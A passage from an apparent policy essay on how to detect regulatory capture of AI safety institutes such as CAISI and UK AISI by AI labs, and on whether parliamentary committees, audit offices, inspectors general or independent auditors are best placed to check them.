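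Distinguishing political control from capture would require finding out who first proposed the halt and whether a lab had talked to that person beforehand. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, according to ABC News, and in November the White House did not respond to the reporter's specific questions about the centre. If a lab did prompt the proposal, both explanations would be true.

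An institute that lacks staff will miss tests and publish late for every lab, mostly where the work is hardest, and should improve when it hires people. Under capture, the gaps would be concentrated on one lab's weak points. Staff rotas and departure dates would help to distinguish understaffing from capture. CAISSI has lost staff and two directors this year and has a small budget, so a thin or late report from it would be unremarkable. But a lab can cause a staff shortage. If it hired three of an institute's five biology testers just before a test of its model, the shortage would explain the missing results but would not rule out the lab's influence.

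Honest agreement is the hardest to distinguish from capture, because the institute and the lab may both have concluded from the same evidence that the risk was low. Carpenter warns in his chapter *Detecting and Measuring Capture* that a match between an agency's decisions and an industry's wishes may only mean that the public interest and the industry's interest coincided. Testers can protect themselves by recording their own conclusion before they hear the lab's. If the two match, the lab's later arguments can't have caused the agreement. It also helps if outside experts without ties to labs reach the same view from the same data.

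A lab may also get easier treatment because the institute knows it well. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) models a regulator that learns about products and responds to political pressure, and shows how it can favour larger firms without being captured. An institute that has tested six of one lab's models might reasonably accept that lab's account of a seventh faster than a newcomer's account of its first. To see whether this trust is justified, the auditor could check how often the lab's earlier claims turned out to be right.

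### Tests that nobody proposed

None of these comparisons would detect cultural capture so complete that testers never think to test for a danger the lab dismisses. If an institute captured in this way leaves the same clean records as a healthy one, those records have a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's view of whether it is captured.

Most such cases would fail Carpenter's standard anyway, because there is no proof of intent. Carpenter and Moss accept that requiring this proof may lead them to miss some capture. The requirement makes sense when accusing a company, but less so when deciding what to test, because an overlooked danger is just as harmful if nobody meant to overlook it. An auditor should therefore be able to report that an institute is overlooking a danger without accusing anyone of causing the oversight.

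Independent researchers could help by repeating the institute's tests on released models and adding their own, including some for dangers the institute had ignored. One missed flaw would prove little, since thousands of users have more time than a small team of testers, but a pattern would be more informative. Suppose outsiders find ten serious flaws of a kind that labs worry about and ten of a kind that labs usually dismiss. If the institute had missed two of the first kind and eight of the second, the p-value would be about 0.02, and the institute would need to explain its choice of tests. But replication can't cover classified tests or unreleased models, and outsiders who trained at the same labs may have the same blind spots.

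The institute should also publish a list of the tests it rejected, with a reason for each. It could describe some only by broad subject, since a precise list of what nobody checks would help an attacker. The list would show whether the institute kept rejecting tests that labs disliked, but it could not include ideas that never came up. To find more of those, the institute could invite proposals each year from biologists, hospitals, security researchers and people whom AI systems have harmed. These proposals could raise dangers the testers had never considered, and the institute would have to answer them. Comparing the list with those of institutes in other countries would also help. An institute that does not test for something most others do should be able to explain why.

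### Who should do the checking

The best checker would see every draft, understand the tests and be independent of both the labs and ministers. No existing candidate meets all three conditions.

| Checker | Access | Skill | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary committee | Witnesses and published questions; seldom drafts or secret results | Good at questioning, little capacity to rerun a test | Separate from the institute and the labs, but party loyalties matter |
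| Audit office | Files and interviews with staff | Strong on procedure, limited on AI | Reports to the legislature |
| Inspector general | The department's files; can investigate individuals | Strong on misconduct, limited on AI | Works within the department, and the president can dismiss the holder |
| Independent auditor | Whatever the law or the access agreement grants | Can hire AI testers | Depends on who appoints and pays the auditor, and on ties to labs |

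Committees are useful because they can make people answer in public. On 13 October 2026, British MPs heard former OpenAI and Anthropic employees explain why they had left over safety concerns. The MPs then put that evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, who also answered questions about how they work with UK AISI. The institute appeared on the last panel, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Conflicting accounts are easier to notice when all sides testify on the same day.

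Committees can also publish correspondence. When Onwurah questioned Clifford's move to Anthropic, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked for an answer within two weeks and told the minister it intended to publish both letters.

But MPs depend on what witnesses choose to reveal. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that in 2024, when some labs had not given the institute access to their models before release, a committee called on the next government to name any developers that had refused. Seven of the 11 members of the committee that held the October hearing also belong to the governing party. They can still criticise ministers, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has since listed ten gaps in the government's approach to AI safety, including the lack of independent verification of safety claims.

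An audit office can read records that a committee never sees. GAO's auditors also looked at the Federal Reserve, in *Large Bank Supervision* (2017), and at a third bank regulator, in *Bank Supervision* (2020), so they could compare the agencies' habits. For example, they could tell the OCC that one regional Federal Reserve Bank has a scribe record changes and disagreements at the meetings where examiners discuss their findings. The OCC disagreed with five of GAO's nine recommendations but eventually carried out seven. Persistence and publicity evidently achieved a lot, even though GAO could not compel the OCC to act.

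The OCC audit was also slow, running from April 2016 to January 2019, almost as long as UK AISI has existed. GAO was assessing the risk of capture, so it checked whether the OCC's procedures and records were good enough, not whether a bank had swayed a particular decision. An audit office could do the same at an institute, but it would need outside help to judge whether a change to a biology finding was correct.

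An inspector general suits cases in which one person may have done something wrong. After the OCC reviewed a departing examiner's work and noted possible violations, it referred the case to the Treasury's inspector general. An inspector general is much less suited to investigating a gradual change in what a whole team considers worth testing. In a case at CAISI, the Commerce Department's inspector general would also have trouble tracing an instruction back to the White House. British departments have no close equivalent to an inspector general.

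An independent auditor is the best choice to match records, run blind reviews and test rival explanations each year, because the job requires full access and technical skill. Most people with that skill have worked at a lab or might like to, so the auditor's team should combine AI testers with investigators from outside the industry. The auditor should serve a single fixed term, hold no shares in AI companies and publish the same kind of record of job talks as the testers. The national audit office can check the auditor's methods every few years, and a parliamentary committee can question the auditor, the institute and the labs about the results. In the United States, GAO would be the safest place to start because it answers to Congress, not the White House.
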